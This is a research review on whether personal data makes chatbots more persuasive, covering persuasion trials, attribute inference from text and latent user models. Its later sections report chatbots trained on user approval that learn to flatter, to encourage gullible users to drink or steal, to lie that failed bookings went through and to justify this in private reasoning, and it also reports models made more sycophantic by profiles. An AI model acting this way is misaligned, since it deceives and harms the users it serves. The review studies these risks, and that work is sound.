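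Personality seems to be a poor guide to what will persuade someone. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, reviewed 41 studies and found that digital traces such as Likes predict only about 5% of the variance in personality (a correlation of about 0.22). An advertiser using such predictions to guess whether someone was more or less extraverted than average would be right about 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. Perla and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy in some studies mainly to weaker methods. They also found that messages matched to personality had negligible effects on behaviour, and that the combined effect of predicting personality and then tailoring the message was close to zero after they adjusted for flaws in the studies.

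The two reviews are compatible because they cover different kinds of knowledge about people. Someone who has spent the week searching for running shoes probably wants to buy a pair, and an advertiser can act on that without knowing whether that person is an introvert.

A wrong guess about the recipient can also hurt the sender. Yale Alumni Magazine describes an experiment in which an imaginary politician promised to represent Latinos' interests. Latino voters rated the candidate about the same as they did after a generic promise to the middle class, but voters who weren't Latino rated the candidate about 25 points lower out of 100. A beauty retailer that mistakes an extravert for an introvert is unlikely to cause as much offence, but its wrong guesses will still cancel some of the benefit of its right ones.

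## Do chatbots persuade better when they know whom they are talking to?

In the advertising experiments, Tappin and colleagues had to choose from existing videos, but a chatbot can write a new argument for each person and revise it when the person objects. If a shortage of suitable messages limited the effect of tailoring, personal data should help a chatbot more than an advertiser.

To find out, researchers need to randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether they receive data about the user. They then compare how much each group changes its mind. Some of the best-known results come from experiments that made a different comparison.

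### Evidence for a gain

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, who also ran the Facebook experiments on personality. ChatGPT wrote messages about consumer products, politics and health to match the recipient's psychological profile, such as their personality or political ideology. People found these messages more persuasive than messages without personalisation, and the matched messages also had more effect on how much people were willing to pay or donate.

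*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested debates instead of single messages. According to a summary in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans across a wide range of political topics when it had personal data about its opponents. Personalisation worked on people with weak or moderate opinions, but not on people with strong ones.

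We can't tell from a win over humans how much the personal data contributed, because GPT-4 differs from a human debater in other ways, such as being able to produce fluent, well-informed arguments in seconds. Measuring the data's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

Yazan and colleagues describe another case in which the comparison changed the conclusion. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which chatbots tailored political arguments to participants' stated preferences. When the researchers later analysed which strategies had worked, personalisation ranked as the most effective. In a fourth experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot that didn't personalise, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. Perhaps the chatbots in the earlier experiments had personalised most with people who were already talkative and open to persuasion.

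The comparison can also mislead in a simpler way, when the two conversations differ in more than personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) mentions a study by White and colleagues in which people gave more to charity after a personalised conversation with a chatbot than after an unpersonalised one. But the unpersonalised conversation was also about an unrelated topic, which might explain the difference just as well.

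### Little or no gain

Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested this question directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 try to change the minds of about 3,700 Americans, half of them on immigration and half on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had written for them using their age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology. The researchers told GPT-4 not to mention these details openly.

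Personalised and non-personalised messages both changed people's attitudes, but the personalised ones were not detectably more persuasive. Most of the approaches in the study moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Argyle and colleagues also tested two kinds of six-turn conversation, but GPT-4 had the personal data in both, so the effect of the data can be measured only from the written messages.

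Other researchers have had similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), cited by Argyle and colleagues, found little gain when a language model customised political messages. In the warden study by Wachowiak and colleagues, personality profiles made no detectable difference.

In all of these studies, people knew they were taking part in research. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) instead used real advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote ads for four demographic groups by adapting the tone and language, introducing themes relevant to the group, or emphasising different parts of the source material. None of these strategies significantly increased engagement compared with ads that weren't personalised, and some reduced it for certain groups.

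El Fraihi and colleagues also surveyed people on how appealing they found the ads, and the answers didn't always match what users did on the platforms. This is a reason to be careful with studies that rely on ratings of persuasiveness.

The researchers also found that when a model wrote an ad for a particular group, the wording alone could shift Meta's delivery towards that group by up to 8%, although they had given no instruction to target it. The same divergent delivery complicated the 2017 Facebook experiments. An advertiser who only tailors the message may therefore also be selecting the audience, within the limits set by the platform's predictions of who will find an ad relevant.

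### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments include more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, enough to measure effects that smaller studies would miss.

Participants rated their agreement with a set of political statements from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 5 pp in this study means that the average rating ended up 5 points higher than the control group's, not that 5% of people changed sides.

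Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models personal data in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it to the model's instructions. Another was to train models on earlier conversations together with this information and nine other facts about each participant, including age, gender, ideology and party.

The third used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The ordinary reward model used only the conversation so far, while the personalised version also used all the personal data. This kind of reward model is an uplift model, and the procedure is the same as in the example of the woman and her dog, except that the score measures political agreement instead of calm.

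Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 pp to an effect of 8.5 pp, a relative gain of about 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64 pp, so the gain is probably real, but no method added more than 1 pp in any of the experiments. Other changes usually made more difference:

| Change | Added effect | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model data about the user | 0.43 pp | 8.5 pp |
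| Adding a reward model to a commercial model | 0.63 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power (predicted) | 1.59 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp | 8.3 pp |
| Adding a reward model to an open Llama model | 2.32 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 pp | 8.6 pp |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 pp | 6.9 pp |

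The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. The gap in persuasiveness between them was about eight times the average effect of using personal data. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one pair of models against an average of three personalisation methods, but even the best of those methods had an effect well below the 3.5 pp gap between the models.

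Using a reward model increased persuasion much more for the open Llama models than for commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models may produce more consistent drafts, so the reward model has less to choose between. In the study's preprint, they report that a reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So someone with modest resources could build a persuasive chatbot without profiling anyone.

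The models persuaded mainly through information. People's views tended to shift by about 0.30 percentage points more for each extra checkable claim a model made, so knowing the user had roughly the same effect as adding one or two claims. Strategies borrowed from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Many of these claims were false, though. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings moved people by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed. In those conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods may have been a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But a chatbot that persuades people with many claims, nearly a third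 of them wrong, is deceiving them to some extent, and it can do so without a user model.

The size of the study also helps to reconcile it with the null results. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could have detected differences larger than about 1.5 pp. The number of participants an experiment needs grows with the square of the precision it requires:

(1.5 ÷ 0.43)² ≈ 12

So, other things being equal, they would have needed about twelve times as many people to detect a gain of 0.43 percentage points. They had a little over 300 people in each group on each topic. Their result is what we'd expect if personal data helps very slightly.

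Argyle and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4 was no more persuasive than reading a single message from it, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation had a large advantage. Hackenburg's study had far more participants and models, so its result probably deserves more weight. It also found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

### When tailoring backfires

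Personal data could still make some messages worse, even with an average gain of 0.43 pp. Caffier and colleagues looked for such cases by giving some people messages meant for someone else. They showed Americans six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity, and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and humans wrote the other three. In each set, one post was generic, one suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one suited a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man saw a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman.

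In the first experiment, with 658 people, the personalised posts did not raise significantly more money than the generic ones. They raised more than the mismatched ones, so a comparison with only the mismatched posts would have made personalisation look more useful than it was, as in the beauty experiment.

In the second experiment, with 642 people, personalisation did help. The average personalised post received 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones, a gain of about a quarter of a cent. All six posts competed for the same bonus, so some of the gain may have been money that readers would otherwise have given to the other charities, not money they would have kept.

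Participants also rated how persuasive they found each post on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's personalised and generic posts scored almost the same, 4.93 and 4.94, but its mismatched posts scored only 4.55. The human writers' mismatched posts did not score lower than their other posts, perhaps because the writers followed the profile less closely.

These errors were extreme because the mismatched posts addressed someone of the opposite politics and religiosity. A real user model would usually get only one or two things wrong.

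Even correct information can backfire. Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people a fictional problem, so none of them could already have an opinion about it. In it, the city of Harborview is considering flood barriers, and experts recommend setting aside money for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but presented them in four different ways.

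For some participants, the assistant said it would base its explanations on their background, such as their job or hobby, and then used analogies from that field. For others, it was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. A third group got both, and a fourth got a plain assistant with neither. The plain assistant was the most persuasive, measured by the change in people's confidence. Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive. Combining them restored some of the effect, but did not make it more persuasive than the plain version.

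In all four groups, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, which argued against experts. How the assistant presented its arguments made no detectable difference to this decision.

The tailoring in this experiment was clumsy. The assistant explained flood barriers through a person's interest in tennis, for example, and told them it was doing so. Yeo and colleagues found that ads worked better when they drew subtly on someone's behaviour than when they openly used personal details, and the same may be true of chatbots. But in the experiment by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 used personal data without drawing attention to it, and tailoring also produced no detectable gain.

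### Five days of advice

Most of these experiments involved a single encounter, whereas many people talk to the same chatbot every day. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair strained ones.

The researchers assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One remembered nothing from day to day. Another received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a description of the person that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from their answers to a long questionnaire about their background, psychology, hobbies and life events.

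None of the chatbots had instructions to persuade anyone of a particular view, so the trial mainly tests whether personal data makes people more attached to a chatbot or more inclined to rely on it. Personal data mostly had neither effect. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful, but at about the same rate in all three groups. At the end, participants did a task in which an AI suggested new uses for a household object. Those who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the AI's impossible suggestions than the others did.

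After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot they have just started using seems to know things about them. That can't be the full explanation, because the memory of the chatbot that had one was still empty on the first day. That chatbot had only the instructions on how to personalise, so those instructions may have caused the difference. The questionnaire group gradually caught up over the following days.

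The results on disclosure are more worrying. All three groups described their conversations as about equally intimate, but the number of personal details in people's messages grew faster among those whose chatbot had a memory. They disclosed 3.3 details on average, compared with 3.0 in the group without personalisation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This analysis was also exploratory, so the effect may not be real. If it is, a chatbot that remembers what people tell it may lead them to reveal more without noticing, which would add to its user model.

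After five days, people who had used the chatbot with a memory or the one without personalisation had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Memory doesn't seem to be the cause, since the group whose chatbot remembered nothing showed the same decline. The questionnaire group showed no such decline. Akbulut and colleagues guess that a chatbot drawing on a large bank of survey answers may seem more like a machine, and therefore less like a substitute for a friend. The decline matters for a safety layer, which often has to persuade someone to talk to another person.

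### A chatbot with something to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) varied the chatbot's goal, whereas the experiments above varied the information it had. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, and told them they would receive it. Without telling the participants, they randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or more suitable than the rest.

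Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which showed them five books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, it listed the sponsored book first, with the catalogue's description. In the other versions, it wrote the descriptions itself and had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored book.

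Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column shows how accurate they were on average, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero:

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
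| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The search page hardly influenced people, who picked a sponsored book about as often as if they had chosen at random (20% of the time). Replacing the page with a chatbot made no significant difference. When the chatbot was told to persuade people, the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled, and warning them about this had little effect.

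The chatbot had no profile of the participants and knew only what they typed while looking for a book. Its instructions, which Salvi and colleagues published in full, contain no facts about them. The chatbot linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes much more often than it did other books, and participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when their conversations contained more of this personalisation.

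However, two other tactics predicted success better. The chatbot Added caveats and warnings to its descriptions of the other books, or described those books in a flat, unappealing way. Neither tactic requires knowing anything about the reader. The chatbot chose its own tactics, so we can't be sure which ones caused the result, but making the other books less attractive seems to have mattered at least as much as appealing to the reader's taste.

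The stakes were low, since about two-thirds of participants took a dollar when Salvi and colleagues offered it in place of their book. It is presumably easier to sway someone's choice of a book they value at less than a dollar than their choice of a mortgage. But people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, so they don't seem to have regretted their choice. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

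The rise of 34 percentage points in this experiment is not directly comparable to the 0.43 points from personal data, because choosing between five unfamiliar novels is very different from revising a political opinion. Unlike the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one could also write its own descriptions. Still, the experiment shows that a company can get a large effect by changing a chatbot's instructions, without collecting more data about its users.

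### Why does a profile add so little?

One likely reason is that a chatbot without a profile still learns a lot from the conversation. If someone writes that she opposes a policy because it costs too much, the chatbot can respond to that objection, and knowing her age and marital status will rarely improve the reply. Even the generic messages in the study by Argyle and colleagues were written to oppose the reader's existing position. Since they already used the most relevant fact about the reader, adding other facts made less difference.

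The profiles may also have contained the wrong kind of facts. Yazan and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz, who argue that tailoring to someone's demographics won't work unless those demographics matter to that person, and that chatbots should use deeper traits such as personality or moral values. This would fit the positive results from 2024, in which ChatGPT tailored its messages to personality. But in their review, Perla and colleagues found that messages matched to personality had negligible effects on behaviour, so deeper traits may not help much either. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some hard-to-obtain information might work better than the usual facts.

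The topic may matter too. Yeo and colleagues found that personalisation helped in commercial advertising but not in political advertising, and most of the experiments with chatbots have been political. Hackenburg and colleagues take their results as a sign that people respond to political arguments in similar ways, as earlier studies of political ads had suggested. The debate study suggests that tailoring works better when opinions are weaker. But weak opinions can't be enough, because nobody had an opinion about Harborview's flood barriers and tailoring failed there too.

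The best estimate is that a short profile of the user makes a chatbot about 5% more persuasive on political issues. The gain could be larger for shopping and personal advice, where there is less evidence.

### What the trials leave out

The profiles in these trials were smaller than those a technology company could hold. The models in the largest study had at most a rating, a short explanation and nine facts. The richest profile came from a questionnaire that took about 26 minutes. No chatbot in these trials had a year of someone's private conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that emails, browsing history or calendars might have different effects. They also told their chatbots to use only what people had stated and not to infer anything further.

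None of the trials set out to study people in crisis, either, and doing so ethically would be hard. As with the voter suppression ads, a small average effect could include a large effect on a few people. A gain of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by less than half a point, or that one person in a hundred moved by 43 points and nobody else moved. The second is unlikely for ordinary political issues, but it would matter a great deal if that one person were someone like the user with depression who asks about sleeping pills.

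The trials also tested tailoring but not selection, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random and the chatbots could not choose whom to approach. Selection could have a much larger effect. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average conversation moved people by 9.4 pp overall, but by 15.2 pp among those who initially disagreed. A campaign that approached only people who initially disagreed would gain almost 6 pp per conversation from knowing a single fact about each person, more than thirteen times the gain from using personal data to tailor arguments.

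Part of this difference arises because people who already agree can't shift their views as far. But selection is still useful to a persuader, because it avoids wasting time on those people. Two separate questions are whether a record of someone's distress would be as useful for selection as a record of their opinions, and whether a chatbot could learn to single out vulnerable users by itself.

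## Can a language model find and exploit a person's weaknesses without a profile?

People in the persuasion trials often gave the chatbot the information it needed, for example by explaining why they opposed a policy. They are less likely to say that they are gullible, lonely or close to a relapse. To exploit such a weakness without a profile, a chatbot has to infer it from a conversation about another topic, and something has to lead the chatbot to use it. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately.

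### What ordinary text gives away

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of how much a few everyday sentences can reveal. In it, someone complains about traffic at a roundabout near the Industrial Area, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. The person also remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening ceremony of the Asian Games. The place names and vocabulary point to Doha, Qatar, and the memory suggests an age of about 28 to 33, although the person states neither.

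Researchers call this attribute inference. The usual method, which *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) credits to Staab and colleagues, requires no special training. Someone pastes a person's writing into a language model, between instructions that ask for the person's age, location or gender. Anyone with access to a chatbot and someone's public posts can try it.

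Removing names and addresses doesn't reliably stop a language model from finding and exploiting a person's weaknesses. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes browser extensions that highlight personal details before a user sends a message, and notes that they work poorly against indirect clues, such as a landmark that exists in only one city. Clues can also come from material the person didn't write. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini guessed facts about people from the online ads they had seen. It chose the right age bracket 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always choosing the most common bracket, and its average error was less than one bracket. Income was hard to guess for both Gemini and human judges.

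Ordinary chats with a chatbot seem to reveal less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested whether the language model Kimi could guess facts about users from real conversations. For most attributes, Kimi did no better than a rule that always guesses the largest group. It scored 58.6 for gender, against the rule's 49.8, but only 33.0 for education, against the rule's 59.7. A better model might not have done much better, because someone who asks for a pasta recipe reveals little about their schooling.

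### Looking inside the model

A model may also hold information that it doesn't give when asked. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small program trained to predict a fact from the numbers a model computes while processing text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. They had too few real conversations with known facts about the user, so they had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. After each conversation, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the numbers at its last word. On conversations left out of training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

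These scores prove less than they seem to. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier that counts short sequences in the text of the same conversations and has no access to the model. It was right 92% to 98% of the time. Garg calls this the floor, and compares it with a ceiling, the best score that anyone could get from the full text:

share of possible gain = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

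With a baseline of 95%, a probe can hardly show that the model has inferred anything beyond what is obvious from the wording. The test was too easy because the role-played users had instructions to make their age or gender show. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out that Llama 2 has a latent user model.

Chen and colleagues also shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction that a probe associated with one kind of user, such as a richer or a poorer one, and repeated the same question. GPT-4 could then match the answers to the kinds of user for 93% to 100% of the questions. For example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers shifted it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. This shows that someone with access to a model's internals can change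 how it treats a user without writing anything into a profile or a prompt. Because the shift was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often the model treats poorer users this way in normal use.

The researchers also built a dashboard that showed the model's guesses, and 19 people tried it. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 people had degrees, and at least 17 were under 35. A rule that always guessed an adult woman with a university education would have scored at least 82%. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as female. Nobody had shifted the numbers in his case, so the wrong guess and the wrong advice seem to have had the same cause.

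Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, tried to separate what is true of a user from what the model assumes. They prompted Llama 3.1 to write a Wikipedia-style summary or an obituary of the user, and took the gender it described as the model's assumption. They then trained a second model, a decoder, to answer questions about the user from Llama's internal numbers. On real conversations, the decoder identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, while asking Llama directly gave the correct answer 56% of the time. The decoder matched Llama's assumption 73% of the time. Gender was the only attribute they could test this way on real chats, because their questions about other attributes biased the answers too much.

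Latent user models probably exist, but the ones researchers have measured in real conversations are rough. The evidence comes from open models that are small and old by current standards, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial ones. A stronger model would pick up more clues, but only from what people reveal.

### From age and gender to weaknesses

A manipulator would want to know someone's mental state more than their age or gender, which are poor guides to how that person could be exploited. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which language models inferred depression, stress or suicidal thoughts from text, and argues that conversations therefore expose more than users disclose.

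These inferences are difficult to test properly. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) proposes three separate tests: whether the predictions match what people report about themselves, whether they preserve the differences between people, and whether the text contains enough evidence for the inference. A model could do well on one test and badly on another. If it rated every teenager as slightly anxious, for instance, its average error might be small, but it couldn't pick out the one in danger. That would be a problem both for a safety layer and for someone looking for a victim.

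The forum post *Language Models Model Us* argues that inferences about users would make a badly behaved AI system much better able to deceive them. A deceiver has to avoid claims the listener won't believe, which requires knowing what the listener believes. Choi and colleagues point out that honest help also depends on this knowledge. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that an adjustment is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

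### How a chatbot learned to target gullible users

Training can push a model to exploit someone even if nobody intends it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win their users' approval, much as a company might train one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies.

The researchers built four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or drinking. In another, users wanted to book a flight, hotel or event, but the chatbot's booking tool always failed. In the third, users wondered whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and in the fourth, they asked about politics.

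The users were simulated, and a language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

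The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and at first it behaved well in nearly all conversations. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging users to drink or steal. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk users out of their trip. The adviser left out the dangers of whatever the user was considering, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views. One user, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery, was considering selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for tickets, and the chatbot called the plan clever.

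Every simulated user in these first experiments rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Exploitable users gave the chatbot therapist high ratings when it approved of their habit, while the others preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise nearly everyone else properly.

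The reward explains this selectivity. Let q be the probability that a user is exploitable, G the rating gained by giving such a user a harmful reply, and L the rating lost by giving it to anyone else. A harmful reply raises the expected rating when

qG > (1 − q)L

If the chatbot can't tell users apart, q is 2% for everyone, and harmful replies raise the total rating only if G is more than 49 times L, so training would normally favour good advice for all. If it can tell them apart, q is close to 1 for a few users and close to 0 for the rest, and the highest total rating comes from harming the first group and helping everyone else. The ability to distinguish users is therefore part of why harmful replies can raise the total rating.

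In the 2% experiment, however, the chatbot had a profile. Each conversation began with a block labelled "AI memory", which listed the user's age, job, history, habits of thought and character traits. The traits of exploitable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. The block resembles a stored profile much more than a latent user model.

Williams and colleagues then removed the memory. When the user's opening message made it fairly clear whether they were exploitable, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the profile, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the clues were subtle, it struggled to distinguish users after one message but did so easily after two turns. In the hardest version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so only their later replies could show which kind they were.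 The chatbot still gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with exploitable users, compared with 20% with others.

This is the best evidence that a model can learn to find and exploit weak points without a profile. But half the users in these follow-up experiments were exploitable, not 2%, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot without a profile would learn to target a small minority.

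Another variation kept the profile but removed any mention of gullibility. Instead, the profile said that the user liked red if they were exploitable and blue if they weren't. The chatbot also learned faster in this variation, so a label can help a system exploit a weakness if it correlates with the weakness, even if it doesn't describe it.

### Would real users teach a chatbot to do this?

The study's main limitation is its simulated users, because a language model told to be easily swayed may reward things that no real person would. The chatbot was also small and far less capable than its successors, though the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, over three times the size of the original. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective, but their training on conversations of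 up to ten turns was too unstable to show this.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three large collections of real people's choices between chatbot answers. It used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated the user. People chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, but only by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

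In Chatbot Arena, however, a site where members of the public vote on answers, the gap reached 23.4 points when users made mistaken claims about morality or other people. In the collection with the smallest overall gap, people slightly preferred less validating answers to such claims. Real feedback therefore rewards flattery only in some places, whereas Williams and colleagues assumed in their first experiments that it does so everywhere. Their 2% result suggests that a few such places could be enough for a model to learn manipulation.

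A company can also push a model toward inappropriate agreement without any user feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge grade a small Llama model on qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. One of the judge's rubrics, written by another AI model, rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training, models graded on 20 such qualities agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often, on average, than models graded on the opposite qualities. The researchers chose those 20 because they seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 random qualities gave mixed results.

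Standard safety tests may not catch a chatbot that exploits only a few people. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model on tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language. When they let a trained model reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Filtering the worst conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and relied more on talking users out of booking.

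### Steering real people with a model of people in general

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested a simpler system on real people. They trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a game, using records of people who had played it normally. A second system then practised against this network, learning by trial and error how to push its choices in a particular direction, because practising on humans would have taken far too many games. After training, the second system played against new people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs.

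In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares to find rewards. The system tried to make them prefer a target square, but had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each. It placed rewards behind the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

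Another game tested self-control by having people press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The system could choose when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were. Over 350 rounds, players made an average of 11.7 mistakes when the system chose the timing, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random.

In the third game, which was about trust, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the system. The investment tripled, and the system decided how much to return. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalise both sides' earnings, narrowed the gap between them. The two versions differed only in their goals, since both had practised against the same model of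 human behaviour.

None of these systems had a profile of the player. In the self-control game, the system received no information about the individual and exploited players using only what is true of people in general. In the squares game, the system updated its estimate after each choice, so it built a temporary user model from the player's behaviour, as a chatbot might from a conversation.

A strategy that works on one kind of decision-maker may work poorly on another. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the system trained for humans against a standard learning algorithm, it succeeded only 55% of the time, while a system trained for that algorithm succeeded 73% of the time. This suggests that a system trained on a model of one particular person could steer that person better than one trained on a model of the average player, although the experiments did not test that.

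Choosing between squares is very different from deciding whether to start drinking again. It is more like using an app that controls when people get small rewards. *Attractor Inversion* analyses two of these games using an even smaller model of human choice, with only four internal units. It finds that the steering gradually changes a person's overall leaning instead of influencing each choice separately, and it proposes a way to audit reward schedules for this effect.

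### Profiles make chatbots agree too much

In the studies above, a system learned to exploit people because training rewarded it for doing so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested finished chatbots that received a profile but no further training. They wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, each making a claim that called for some correction or caution, and gave them to 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama. Another language model judged whether each reply agreed when it shouldn't have. On examples the researchers also labelled by hand, its judgments matched the human majority 92% of the time.

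The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed when the model received other input before the user's message. The long conversations contained about 32,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 pp |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the user | +3.53 pp |
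| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 pp |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 pp |
| Profile of a different person | little change |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 pp |

Without added context, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, so the profile raised the rate by roughly a third. All 14 models became more agreeable, by anywhere from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The effect therefore depends heavily on which model a company chooses and how it is trained. It was about the same whether the stakes were medium or high.

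The profile increased agreement only when it described the right person, so the increase didn't come simply from giving the model more to process. A conversation about someone's life also increased agreement without a profile, even when the conversation was about a different person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that personal conversation may make a profile partly redundant.

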